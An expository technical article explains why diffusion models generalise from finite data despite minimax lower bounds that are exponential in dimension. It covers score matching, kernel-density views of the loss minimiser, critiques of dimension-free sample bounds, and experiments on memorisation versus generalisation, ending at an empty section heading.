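# Why diffusion models generalise from finite data when classical bounds ask for exponentially many samples

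## How a diffusion model is trained and how it generates

A diffusion model is a generative model, which means it uses a finite set of examples, such as photographs, to produce new ones of the same kind. Training adds random noise to the examples and fits a neural network to remove it. Generation starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a clean image remains. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu's *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models and the closely related flow models are now the main tools for this task. Their uses range from images and video to proteins and molecules.

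A diffusion model's task is to learn a probability distribution. An image is a point in a space with one coordinate for each pixel value, and the number of coordinates is the ambient dimension $d$. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3072$. The $n$ training images are treated as independent draws from an unknown distribution $p$, and the model succeeds if it can make further draws from $p$. In classical theory, even the best possible method needs a number of samples exponential in $d$ if nothing is assumed about $p$. Yet *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) notes that diffusion models routinely work with $n$ comparable to $d$ or smaller.

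### Adding noise and removing it

The forward process takes a clean data point $x$ and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate:

$$y = x + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The noisy point $y$ has distribution $p_\sigma$, which is the data distribution $p$ blurred by a Gaussian of width $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is tiny, $p_\sigma$ is almost $p$. When $\sigma$ is far larger than the spread of the data, $p_\sigma$ is practically pure noise, which is easy to sample. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) uses values of $\sigma$ from 0.002 to 80 for pixel values between −1 and 1.

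(Many papers shrink the data while adding the noise, so that the noisy point is $e^{-t}x + \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\,z$ at time $t$. Dividing by $e^{-t}$ turns this into the form above with $\sigma = \sqrt{e^{2t}-1}$, so results carry over from one convention to the other.)

The reverse process runs from large $\sigma$ to small. Its only ingredient that depends on the data is the score, $\nabla \log p_\sigma(y)$, the direction in which the log-density of noisy data rises fastest. One version is deterministic and follows the equation

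$$\frac{dy}{d\sigma} = -\sigma\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(y),$$

so that the point climbs towards denser regions as $\sigma$ falls. The stochastic version, which Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, analyse, goes twice as far along the score and then adds some fresh noise. A small step from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$ reads

$$y' = y + (\sigma^2 - \sigma'^2)\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(y) + \sqrt{\sigma^2 - \sigma'^2}\; z.$$

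In the limit of small steps, if $y$ has distribution $p_\sigma$ before a step of either version, it has distribution $p_{\sigma'}$ after it. With the exact score, a sampler that starts from the right noise therefore ends with an exact draw from $p$, so the problem of generation reduces to knowing the score at every noise level.

### The score is a denoiser in disguise

Nobody can read the score off a dataset, since it is the gradient of an unknown density. What makes training possible is an old identity, usually called Tweedie's formula:

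$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$ is the average of all clean points that could have produced the noisy point $y$, each weighted by its probability given $y$. The proof starts from the density $p_\sigma(y)$, which is an average over $x$ of Gaussian densities centred at $x$. The gradient of each Gaussian at $y$ is its value there times $(x-y)/\sigma^2$. Dividing by $p_\sigma(y)$ turns the average over $x$ into an average over $x$ given $y$. Mirafzali and Marinescu trace the formula to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins, who credited Maurice Tweedie, and to Koichi Miyasawa's 1961 work on Gaussian noise.

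The quantity $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$ is also the best possible denoiser, in the sense of least mean squared error. Call a candidate denoiser $f$ (it depends on $\sigma$ as well as $y$). For any $f$, the error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|x - f(y)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big\|x - \mathbb{E}[x\mid y]\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big\|\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - f(y)\big\|^2.$$

The first part is the uncertainty about $x$ that remains even with a perfect denoiser, so it does not depend on $f$. Lowering the left-hand side therefore brings $f$ closer to $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$, and $(f(y)-y)/\sigma^2$ closer to the score. This is called denoising score matching. The training loss of a diffusion model is a weighted average of the left-hand side over noise levels.

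Each training step picks a training image $x$, draws a noise level $\sigma$ and a noise vector, and adds the scaled noise to the image to give $y$. It then feeds $y$ to the denoising network $f$ and adjusts the network's parameters to lower $\|f(y)-x\|^2$. Karras and colleagues draw $\ln\sigma$ from a normal distribution with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2, so half of the steps use noise below about 0.3. To generate an image, the deterministic sampler follows the equation $dy/d\sigma = (y - f(y))/\sigma$. A single plain step that halves the noise moves the point halfway towards the network's current estimate of the clean image. With a more refined step, Karras and colleagues needed 35 evaluations of the network per image on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 photographs.

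### How score errors become errors in the output

A trained network never matches the score exactly, so we need to measure how far the generated distribution is from the true one. Three measures are common in this literature. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log\big(p(x)/q(x)\big)$ over draws $x$ from $p$. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to the same event. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn $p$ into $q$.

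These distances can differ greatly. Let $p$ be the standard normal distribution on the line, and let $q$ take the values −1 and +1 with equal probability. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the set $\{-1,+1\}$ has probability one under $q$ and zero under $p$. The KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is only about 0.54, because little of the mass has to move far. Distributions concentrated on thin sets cause the same problem in high dimension, so results about them tend to use the Wasserstein distance.

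For KL divergence there is a clean guarantee. Let $p_f$ be the distribution that the stochastic sampler produces with denoiser $f$, and let $f^\star(y) = \mathbb{E}[x\mid y]$. In the form given by Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_f) \;\le\; \int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) - \frac{f(y)-y}{\sigma^2}\right\|^2 \sigma\, d\sigma \;=\; \int_0^\infty \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(f,\sigma) - \mathrm{MSE}(f^\star,\sigma)}{\sigma^{3}}\, d\sigma,$$

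where MSE is the mean squared denoising error. The result goes back to Song and colleagues, whose version has an extra term for the mismatch between the sampler's starting noise and $p_\sigma$ at the highest noise level. That term vanishes as the highest noise level grows. Their argument compares whole trajectories. The true reverse process and the learned one receive the same amount of random noise at each step and differ only in their drift, and a theorem of Girsanov converts the squared difference in drift, summed over time, into the KL divergence between the two sets of trajectories. Looking only at the endpoints can't make that divergence larger.

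Because of the factor $\sigma^{-3}$, a given excess denoising error contributes a thousand times as much to the bound at $\sigma = 0.1$ as at $\sigma = 1$. The expectation is over fresh noisy data from $p$, not over the $n$ training points, so a low training loss does not by itself make the right-hand side small.

The guarantee covers only the stochastic sampler. For the deterministic one, a small score error is not enough to bound the KL divergence, as *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) explains, and the known guarantees also require accurate derivatives of the score. Real samplers also take finitely many steps, which adds further error. But in the results that Mirafzali and Marinescu collect, the number of steps a stochastic sampler needs grows at most nearly linearly with $d$, provided the score is accurate. So if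 any part of a diffusion model requires exponentially many samples, it must be estimating the score.

### The function that the training loss actually favours

So far every expectation has run over the true distribution $p$. Training has only the points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the loss at noise level $\sigma$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_z \|f(x_i + \sigma z) - x_i\|^2 = \int \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{N}(y;\, x_i, \sigma^2 I)\, \|f(y) - x_i\|^2\, dy.$$

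Suppose that $f$ may be any function whatever. Then its value at one $y$ places no constraint on its value at another, and Karras and colleagues can minimise the integrand separately at each $y$. What remains is a weighted sum of squared distances from $f(y)$ to the training points. Setting its gradient to zero gives the weighted mean:

$$\hat f(y) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(y)\, x_i, \qquad w_i(y) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

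This is the exact minimiser of the training loss. Some authors call it the empirical Bayes denoiser, and the corresponding score the empirical score. The weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates a list of numbers and rescales the results to sum to one. At high noise all the weights are nearly equal, and $\hat f$ returns the mean of the dataset. At low noise nearly all the weight is on the training point closest to $y$, and $\hat f$ returns that point.

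The same function has a second description. Put $\hat f$ into Tweedie's formula and the result is the exact score of

$$\hat p_\sigma(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal{N}(y;\, x_i, \sigma^2 I),$$

which places one Gaussian bump of width $\sigma$ on each training point. Statisticians know $\hat p_\sigma$ as a kernel density estimate, or Parzen estimate, one of the oldest ways of guessing a density from samples. The link predates diffusion models in their present form. As *Deep Energy Estimator Networks* (2018) recounts, Pascal Vincent proved in 2011 that the denoising loss is equivalent to matching the score of a Parzen estimate.

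A sampler that follows the exact minimiser therefore has the same defects as kernel density estimation. Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, show that such a sampler, stopped slightly before the noise reaches zero, in effect picks a training point at random and blurs it. On CIFAR-10 the outputs are recognisable training images with a little Gaussian noise. They also prove that with enough training samples the exact minimiser is close to the true score, so the generated distribution can be close to $p$ even though every output is a blurred copy. Closeness to $p$ (fidelity) is separate from not copying the training data (novelty), and the KL bound covers only fidelity.

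### A dataset of two numbers

All of this fits into one dimension. Take $d = 1$, $n = 2$ and training points at −1 and +1. The softmax weights simplify, and the exact minimiser is

$$\hat f(y) = \tanh(y/\sigma^2).$$

At $y = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the exact minimiser returns 0.46, a weighted average of the two points +1 and −1. At $\sigma = 0.3$, it returns 1 to four decimal places, because the noisy value 0.5 is closer to +1 and the noise is low enough that the nearer point gets almost all the weight.

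Suppose that the two points came from a standard normal distribution. The correct denoiser is then $f^\star(y) = y/(1+\sigma^2)$, which shrinks the noisy value towards zero and does not depend on where the two samples fell. For $y = 0.5$, it returns 0.25 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.46 at $\sigma = 0.3$. The last two columns below give mean squared denoising errors at $\sigma = 0.3$.

| Denoiser | Value at $y=0.5$, $\sigma=1$ | Value at $y=0.5$, $\sigma=0.3$ | Error on the two training points | Error on fresh draws from the normal |
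|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$ | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.0013 | 0.41 |
| $y/(1+\sigma^2)$ | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The training loss of $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$ is about one sixtieth that of $y/(1+\sigma^2)$, but its loss on new data is five times as large. When the deterministic sampler runs down to zero noise with $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$, it sends every positive starting value to +1 and every negative one to −1. With $y/(1+\sigma^2)$, the same sampler divides the starting value by $\sqrt{1+\sigma_{\max}^2}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the noise level at the start, so different starting values give different outputs, which together follow the normal distribution.

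We can't tell from the two numbers alone which function is right. If the data came from a coin flip between −1 and +1, $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$ would be exactly right. The preference for the smoother function must come from something other than the loss, and in this toy case it can come from the denoiser's design. Karras and colleagues build their denoiser as a fixed multiple of $y$ plus a learned correction that starts at zero. For a dataset with variance 1, like this one, the multiplier is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, so training would begin at the correct answer for normal data, and lowering the loss would move the denoiser away from it.

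Photographs are not normally distributed, so a useful image model has to move away from that starting point and learn a great deal from its training images, without becoming the function that merely looks them up. The question is how training on a finite dataset can yield the counterpart of $y/(1+\sigma^2)$ rather than that of $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$.

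## Why estimating an arbitrary distribution takes exponentially many samples

Two samples on a line were too few to determine whether a denoiser should shrink its input or move it to the nearest sample. More samples rule out more candidates, at a rate that depends on which distributions are possible to begin with. For several broad classes of distributions, statisticians know how many samples the best possible method needs, even if no one has found it.

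### Minimax risk

Fix a class $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions and a measure of error $\ell$. An estimator $\hat p$ is any rule that turns $n$ samples into a guess at the distribution. The minimax risk is

$$R_n(\mathcal{P}) = \inf_{\hat p}\; \sup_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat p, p).$$

In the definition of $R_n$, the expectation averages an estimator's error over random datasets of size $n$. The supremum gives the estimator's largest average error over all distributions in the class, and the infimum gives the smallest such worst-case error over all estimators. Since the infimum covers every estimator, with no limit on computing time, a lower bound on $R_n$ applies to neural networks as well as kernel density estimates.

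Without any restriction on $\mathcal{P}$, the risk in total variation does not fall as $n$ grows. Suppose that $p$ puts equal mass on a number of unknown points much larger than $n$. The $n$ samples reveal at most $n$ of these points and give no information about where the others lie, so the error of any method stays near the maximum of 1. This holds for every $n$, because the number of points can always be made larger. "Arbitrary" therefore has to mean arbitrary within some class, usually one defined by smoothness. A density of smoothness $s$ has, roughly, $s$ derivatives that are all bounded by a fixed constant.

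### One bump per cell

The exponential comes from a construction that is simple enough to follow in full. Start with the uniform density on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions and cut every axis into pieces of length $h$. This gives $h^{-d}$ small cells. In each cell, either leave the density alone or add a small bump:

$$p_b(x) = 1 + h^s \sum_i b_i\, w\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right), \qquad b_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

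Here $x_i$ is the corner of cell $i$, and $w$ is a fixed smooth function that vanishes at the edges of the cell. Its positive and negative parts cancel, so the total mass stays at one. The height $h^s$ is as large as the smoothness condition allows, because squeezing a bump into width $h$ multiplies its $s$-th derivative by $h^{-s}$, and the factor $h^s$ cancels that. Each switch $b_i$ can be set independently, so the class contains $2^{h^{-d}}$ densities.

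Now consider a single cell and ask whether its bump is on. About $nh^d$ of the samples fall there. The bump moves a fraction of about $h^s$ of them from the negative part to the positive part. Detecting it is like detecting that a coin is biased by $h^s$, which takes about $h^{-2s}$ tosses. So the cell reveals its switch only if

$$n h^d \gtrsim h^{-2s}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n \gtrsim h^{-(d+2s)}.$$

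With fewer samples, any method gets a constant fraction of the switches wrong, because the other cells carry no information about this one. Each mistake costs about $h^s \cdot h^d$ in total variation, and with $h^{-d}$ cells the total error is about $h^s$. Setting $\varepsilon = h^s$ gives the number of samples for error $\varepsilon$:

$$n \approx \varepsilon^{-2} \cdot \varepsilon^{-d/s}.$$

The first factor is the number of samples per cell and the second is the number of cells. Only the second is exponential in $d$. Solving for the error gives $\varepsilon \approx n^{-s/(d+2s)}$.

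That many samples are also enough, up to constants. One way to see this is to write the density as a sum of waves, as *Approximation Families and the Statistical Efficiency of Denoising Score Matching* (Miyatake, 2026) does for periodic densities. There are about $F^d$ waves with frequency up to $F$. Leaving out the higher-frequency waves adds a squared error of about $F^{-2s}$, and estimating each remaining coefficient adds about $1/n$, or $F^d/n$ in total. The two errors balance at $F = n^{1/(d+2s)}$. The resulting KL divergence is of order $n^{-2s/(d+2s)}$, the square of the total variation rate, and Miyatake proves that no method achieves a better rate.

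### Rates for diffusion models

Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023) proved in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* that diffusion models very nearly reach this limit. They assume that the density has smoothness $s$ on a cube, lies between two positive constants there, and has extra smoothness near the boundary. They also assume that training finds the lowest loss among sparse networks whose size grows with $n$, but more slowly than $n$. The expected total variation error is then at most $n^{-s/(d+2s)}$ times a power of $\log n$, and every estimator has a worst-case error of at least order $n^{-s/(d+2s)}$.

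The proof depends on the cap on network size, because without it training would end at the exact minimiser, which also needs exponentially many samples, though for a different reason. A network of size $N$ can match the score to a squared error of about $N^{-2s/d}$, and fitting its parameters adds an error of about $N/n$. The two errors balance at $N = n^{d/(d+2s)}$, which is exactly $h^{-d}$, so the network has about one parameter for each cell of the bump construction.

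By this standard, diffusion training uses data almost as efficiently as possible. But the lower bound still applies to it, so a diffusion model that succeeds with far fewer samples than the bound requires must be learning a distribution much easier to estimate than the worst one in the class.

Measuring error in Wasserstein distance improves the rate only slightly. A misplaced bump adds less error in this distance because its mass has to move only about $h$. Oko and colleagues quote a lower bound of $n^{-(s+1)/(d+2s)}$ for this case, and a modified training scheme, with separate networks for separate ranges of noise, nearly attains it. The exponent still shrinks like $1/d$ as the dimension grows.

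*Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing* (Wibisono, Wu and Yang, 2024) instead puts the assumption on the score itself. It considers densities with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and a Lipschitz score, meaning that the score changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Such a density has about two derivatives, so the bumps have height $h^2$. The score depends on their slope, which is about $h$, so a method that can't detect the bumps has a root-mean-square score error of about $h$. Reaching score error $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$ samples. The paper states this result as a best possible squared error of $n^{-2/(d+4)}$ from $n$ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

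The estimator that attains this is closely related to the exact minimiser. It takes the score of the kernel density estimate at a width $\sigma$ of about $n^{-1/(d+4)}$ and sets a minimum value for the density in the denominator, which prevents extreme values where samples are sparse. Wibisono and colleagues also show that a sampler built on such estimates reaches total variation error $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$ samples, times a factor that grows like $d^{d/2}$.

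For $s = 2$, however, the rate of Oko and colleagues corresponds to only $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)/2}$ samples, the square root of that number. The score of clean data is harder to learn than the density, but generation does not need it to the same accuracy. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ blurs away any bump narrower than $\sigma$, so a bump of width $h$ affects the score only while $\sigma$ is below about $h$. Its contribution to the KL bound for the stochastic sampler is about

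$$\int_0^h \big(h^{s-1}\big)^2\, \sigma\, d\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2} h^{2s},$$

which corresponds to a total variation error of order $h^s$, the same as before. So $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$ is the right count for the score of the clean data and a pessimistic one for the generated distribution.

The need for exponentially many samples does not seem to come from a need to remember individual ones. *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models* (Gao, Hung and colleagues, 2026) studies estimators for which changing any one training sample has only a limited effect on the output. At a fixed level of privacy, the optimal rate has the same exponent as without this constraint, so an estimator that reveals little about any one sample can do as well, up to constants and logarithms, as one that stores them all.

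### Discrete data

Text has no derivatives, and without them the counting becomes even simpler. A discrete diffusion model corrupts a sequence by replacing or masking its symbols and learns to undo the damage. In place of the score it learns ratios between the probabilities of sequences that differ in one symbol. Cho and Wu (2026), in *Minimax Optimality of Score-Entropy Discrete Diffusion*, show that with nothing assumed about the distribution, the best achievable KL divergence is of order

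$$\frac{\text{number of possible sequences}}{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Each sequence now acts as a cell of its own. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of length 100.

Cho and Wu's estimator sets the ratio for two sequences to the ratio of their counts in the data, unless one of them is too rare, in which case it uses $1/n$. In an experiment on binary strings with $n$ fixed at 20 million, the total score error rose from about 0.000006 at length 5 to 0.79 at length 20, where there are about a million possible strings. Cho and Wu contrast their result with a bound by Shintaro Wakasugi and Taiji Suzuki that also falls as $1/n$. That bound assumes enough smoothness for information about one sequence to carry over to others, whereas a table of counts treats each sequence separately.

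### What 6400 pixels would require

Greyscale images of 80 by 80 pixels have dimension $d = 6400$. For a total variation error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula $n \approx \varepsilon^{-2-d/s}$ gives $n \approx 10^{2+6400/s}$, ignoring constants.

| Smoothness $s$ | Number of cells | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^{3200}$ | $10^{3202}$ |
| 64 | $10^{100}$ | $10^{102}$ |
| 640 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{12}$ |
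| 6400 | 10 | $10^{3}$ |

The sample count in the first row is large even though the grid is coarse. With $s = 2$ the cells have side $h = \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, so the grid distinguishes only about three brightness levels per pixel. Across 6400 pixels, these levels make about $10^{3200}$ combinations, and each combination needs about 100 samples of its own.

In the last row $h$ is 0.9996, and the formula gives only ten cells in the cube. This count is only formal, because a cube can't be divided into ten cells of that size. A density with 6400 controlled derivatives can barely change independently from one region to the next, so samples from one region give information about the density everywhere. The difficulty depends on the ratio $d/s$, so high dimension is not a problem if smoothness rises along with it.

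The low numbers in the table are more suspect than the high ones, because the table ignores constants that depend on $d$. Mixtures of Gaussians of width 1 are infinitely smooth, and Wibisono and colleagues note that the error in estimating them falls at a rate of nearly $1/n$. But in $d$ dimensions, the lower bound they cite for one common squared distance between densities is $(\log n)^d/n$. For $d = 6400$, $(\log n)^d$ exceeds $n$ for any dataset of up to about $10^{31{,}000}$ samples.

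The lower bound for scores also leaves a gap, because it holds $d$ fixed while $n$ grows, and its constant might shrink as $d$ rises. Wibisono and colleagues therefore say that their rate suggests exponential growth in $d$, but that this has not yet been proved rigorously for scores. For densities, they credit Daniel McDonald with a 2017 proof that lets the dimension grow.

Smoothness alone is unlikely to explain why image models generalise. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with $d = 3072$, and by the same formula, an error of 0.1 would require a density with about 1140 bounded derivatives. Nobody has given a reason to expect the density of photographs to be that smooth. If photographs lie near a thin surface in pixel space, their density is very rough, and the relevant rates involve the intrinsic dimension $k$ instead of $d$.

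### Bounds that seem to avoid the dimension

Several papers nevertheless give sample bounds for diffusion models that contain no exponential in $d$. Since the lower bound covers every method, each of these bounds must either rely on an assumption that excludes the bump densities or contain a quantity that becomes enormous for them.

In *On the Generalization Properties of Diffusion Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) bound the KL divergence by about $n^{-2/5}$ if training stops at the right time. Their network has one hidden layer with random, frozen incoming weights, so training adjusts only the outgoing weights. They assume that the data lie in a bounded region and that an infinitely wide version of this network can represent the best score function with outgoing weights of finite norm.

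However, the constant in front of $n^{-2/5}$ includes the norm. Li and colleagues argue that the norm is finite for bounded data, but it can still be exponentially large in $d$. The bound also has a separate term for the error of the best network of the given width. The norm and this error term cannot both be modest for every bump density, because the bound would then beat the minimax rate, which is impossible.

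The assumption is more explicit in the work of Gupta, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Diffusion Model Training*. For a network with $P$ parameters and depth $D$, they need about

$$n \approx \frac{d^2 P D}{\varepsilon^3}$$

samples, up to logarithms. (The generated distribution is then within total variation $\varepsilon$ of one that is itself very close to the truth in Wasserstein distance.) They assume that some network of this size represents the score accurately at every noise level, and that training finds the network with the lowest loss.

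Their proof counts candidate networks. If a network's score is wrong on a noticeable share of the data, the probability that it fits $n$ samples as well as the right network falls exponentially in $n$. The number of samples therefore has to exceed the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different networks, which is roughly $PD$. The proof ignores errors on a small share of the data because rare outliers can dominate the average error. If one sample in a thousand comes from a far-off cluster, a small dataset may miss that cluster, and the squared score error there can be huge.

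The same count applied to the bump class brings back the exponential dependence on $d$. That class has $2^{h^{-d}}$ members, so the logarithm of their number is of order $h^{-d}$, and a family of networks that represents them all needs $PD$ of at least about that size. Gupta and colleagues contrast their bound with the $(d/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ samples known to suffice for general distributions with light tails, and say that they avoid this exponential dependence by assuming that networks can represent the score.

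Even where the assumption holds, the bound is far too large to explain practice. With $d = 6400$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a network of depth 100 with a hundred million parameters, it requires about $4 \times 10^{20}$ images. It also always requires more samples than the network has parameters, whereas researchers routinely train networks with tens of millions of parameters on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10.

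Gaur, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Diffusion Model Training Without Empirical Risk Minimizer Access*, drop the assumption that training finds the lowest loss. They analyse stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters in small steps, and obtain a bound of about $d^2\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples. (They also argue that the bound of Gupta and colleagues should scale as $\varepsilon^{-5}$ once the errors that accumulate over the sampler's steps are included.) They instead assume that the loss is smooth in the parameters and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient is small only when the loss is near its minimum, so training can't get stuck where the loss is high.

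Here the exponential dependence on the dimension $d$ has moved into the network size. The theorem requires a width times depth of order $(\varepsilon/\sigma)^{-d/6}$, which is about $10^{1067}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 6400$. The true requirement appears to be even larger. By the paper's own lemma, the squared approximation error falls only as $(\text{width} \times \text{depth})^{-2/d}$, so reducing it to the $\varepsilon^3$ used in the proof would take a width times depth of about $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$, or $10^{9600}$.

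The sample bound does not depend on the network's size, although one would expect a network that large to need a vast number of samples. The proof treats the candidates as a finite set of functions, but the stated result omits the number of functions. No method can learn every light-tailed density from $d^2\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples, so for the densities that are hard to learn, either a hidden constant grows exponentially or the assumptions about the loss fail.

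### The worst case and photographs

All the lower bounds above concern the hardest distribution in a class. For the class with $s = 2$, a typical hard case is a density with $10^{3200}$ switches set by independent coin flips, so it takes $10^{3200}$ bits to write down. A network with a hundred million 32-bit parameters takes 3.2 billion bits. If such a network reproduces the distribution of photographs at all closely, that distribution is very different from the hard case.

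The same classes contain both easy and hard distributions. One example of an easy distribution is a normal distribution in 6400 dimensions with an unknown mean and a covariance known to be the identity. It has light tails and a Lipschitz score, so it belongs to the class for which Wibisono and colleagues derive their rate. Yet averaging about 100,000 samples is enough to learn it to a total variation error of 0.1. The minimax bound doesn't reflect this because it is a supremum over the class, so it describes only the worst member.

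The averaging method works because it assumes a normal distribution, and it would fail badly on most other distributions in the class. Nobody can write down the right family for photographs in advance. An explanation of why diffusion models learn the distribution of photographs has to identify a much smaller class that contains it, and show that a network trained by gradient descent takes advantage of that class without being given a description of it.

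## What trained models do, and in what sense they generalise

Researchers who say that a diffusion model generalises may mean any of four things. Equal loss means the network removes noise from unseen images as accurately as from its training images. Novelty means the generated images are not copies of training images. Fidelity means the distribution of generated images is close to the true one. Agreement means two networks trained on datasets that share no images turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture.

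A useless denoiser can pass three of these tests. Suppose the denoiser returns its input unchanged, so $f(y) = y$. Its mean squared error is $d\sigma^2$ on every image, seen or unseen, so its training and test errors are equal. The right-hand side of the sampler's equation $dy/d\sigma = (y - f(y))/\sigma$ is zero, so the sampler outputs the noise it started from. Every output is novel, and any two such denoisers give the same output from the same noise, but they fail the fidelity test completely because they produce only noise.

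A model that copies its training data shows nearly the opposite pattern. On a small dataset, the exact minimiser has a much lower loss on training images than on new ones, it generates only training images, and two disjoint datasets lead to different outputs. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, still count such a model as high in fidelity because its outputs look like real data, but they reserve "generalisation" for models that have both novelty and fidelity. They also find that the usual distances between sets of images can't distinguish copying from generalising. The copies fail on fidelity too under the stricter standard of total variation, because a distribution on $n$ points is at distance 1 from every density.

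### Two networks, no shared faces

Most later work builds on an experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues. They took CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, reduced the images to 80 by 80 pixels ($d = 6400$), and removed near-duplicates. For each training-set size $n$ = 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, they trained two networks on non-overlapping subsets of the faces. Each network was a 7.6-million-parameter U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then builds it up again. They then started both networks from the same noise image and compared the results.

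Up to $n = 100$, each network produced near-copies of images in its own training set, so the two outputs showed different people. At $n = 1000$, each output resembled a training face but was distorted in some regions. At $n = 100{,}000$, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the closest images in either training set.

The denoising error changed in the same way. With one training image, the error was low on that image and high on all others. As $n$ grew, the training error generally rose and the test error fell, until at 100,000 images the two matched at every noise level. Equal loss, novelty and agreement therefore appeared together. Agreement is the most informative of the three, because two networks with equal average losses could still differ greatly on individual images. If both networks produce the same face, its details can't have come from photographs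 that only one of them saw.

The same team also measured how many training images it took to close the gap between training and test error as image size grew from 20 by 20 to 160 by 160 pixels, with larger networks for larger images. Larger images needed more, but going from 80 to 160 pixels a side, which adds 19,200 dimensions, took far fewer extra images than going from 40 to 80, which adds 4,800. If the requirement were exponential in $d$, the larger step would have taken far more. The team calls these results preliminary, and they show only when training and test error match.

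The result also appeared with photographs of bedrooms instead of faces, and with a plainer convolutional network instead of the U-Net. That network had 700,000 parameters, and 20,000 bedroom images of 32 by 32 pixels were enough for it. The agreement was not perfect, since from some starting points the two networks' paths split about halfway and ended at different faces.

### What later experiments confirmed and qualified

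Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, replicated the main result with the same U-Net and extended it to two other training objectives. They then tested noise levels below $\sigma = 0.05$, where the sampler in the original comparison had stopped. They added noise to real faces and compared the directions in which two networks, each trained on 100,000 faces, moved the image. The directions were very similar at $\sigma = 1$, but at $\sigma = 0.001$ their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was only 0.55.

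This difference would be invisible in a picture, because 0.001 is less than one grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image. It could matter a great deal for the KL bound, which weights excess denoising error by $\sigma^{-3}$. Part of the divergence may arise because training rarely samples such low noise levels, so it doesn't prove that 100,000 faces contain too little information.

The figure of 100,000 also depends on how long the networks train. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), two networks trained on disjoint sets of 2,048 faces generated nearly identical images for a while, but their outputs diverged as each began to memorise with more training. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, also found the change from copying training images to generating new ones as $n$ grows on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and photographs of churches.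 Smaller networks made the change at smaller $n$.

Pham also found that, around the transition, some generated images are far from every training image but nearly identical to other images the model generates. Pham calls these outputs spurious. A check for copies of training images would miss them because they are novel, but a model that keeps producing the same images does not reproduce the data distribution faithfully.

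In ordinary training, a network can also improve by one of the four meanings of generalisation while getting worse by another. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 networks on different sets of 1,024 small greyscale faces. Agreement between the networks peaked early and then declined, so their outputs came to depend more on which faces each had been trained on, while the loss on unseen faces kept improving for some time. Fewer than one output in a thousand was a copy by a common rule, which counts an output as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Yet some outputs had begun to share features with particular training faces.

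Even some of the strongest openly available image models have a lower denoising error on training images than on held-out ones. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured this gap on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on CIFAR-10. It appeared mostly at intermediate noise and widened with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets. So the perfect match between training and test loss at $n = 100{,}000$ in the face experiment describes one network and one training run, and we shouldn't assume it for diffusion models in general.

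### Different networks trained on the same images

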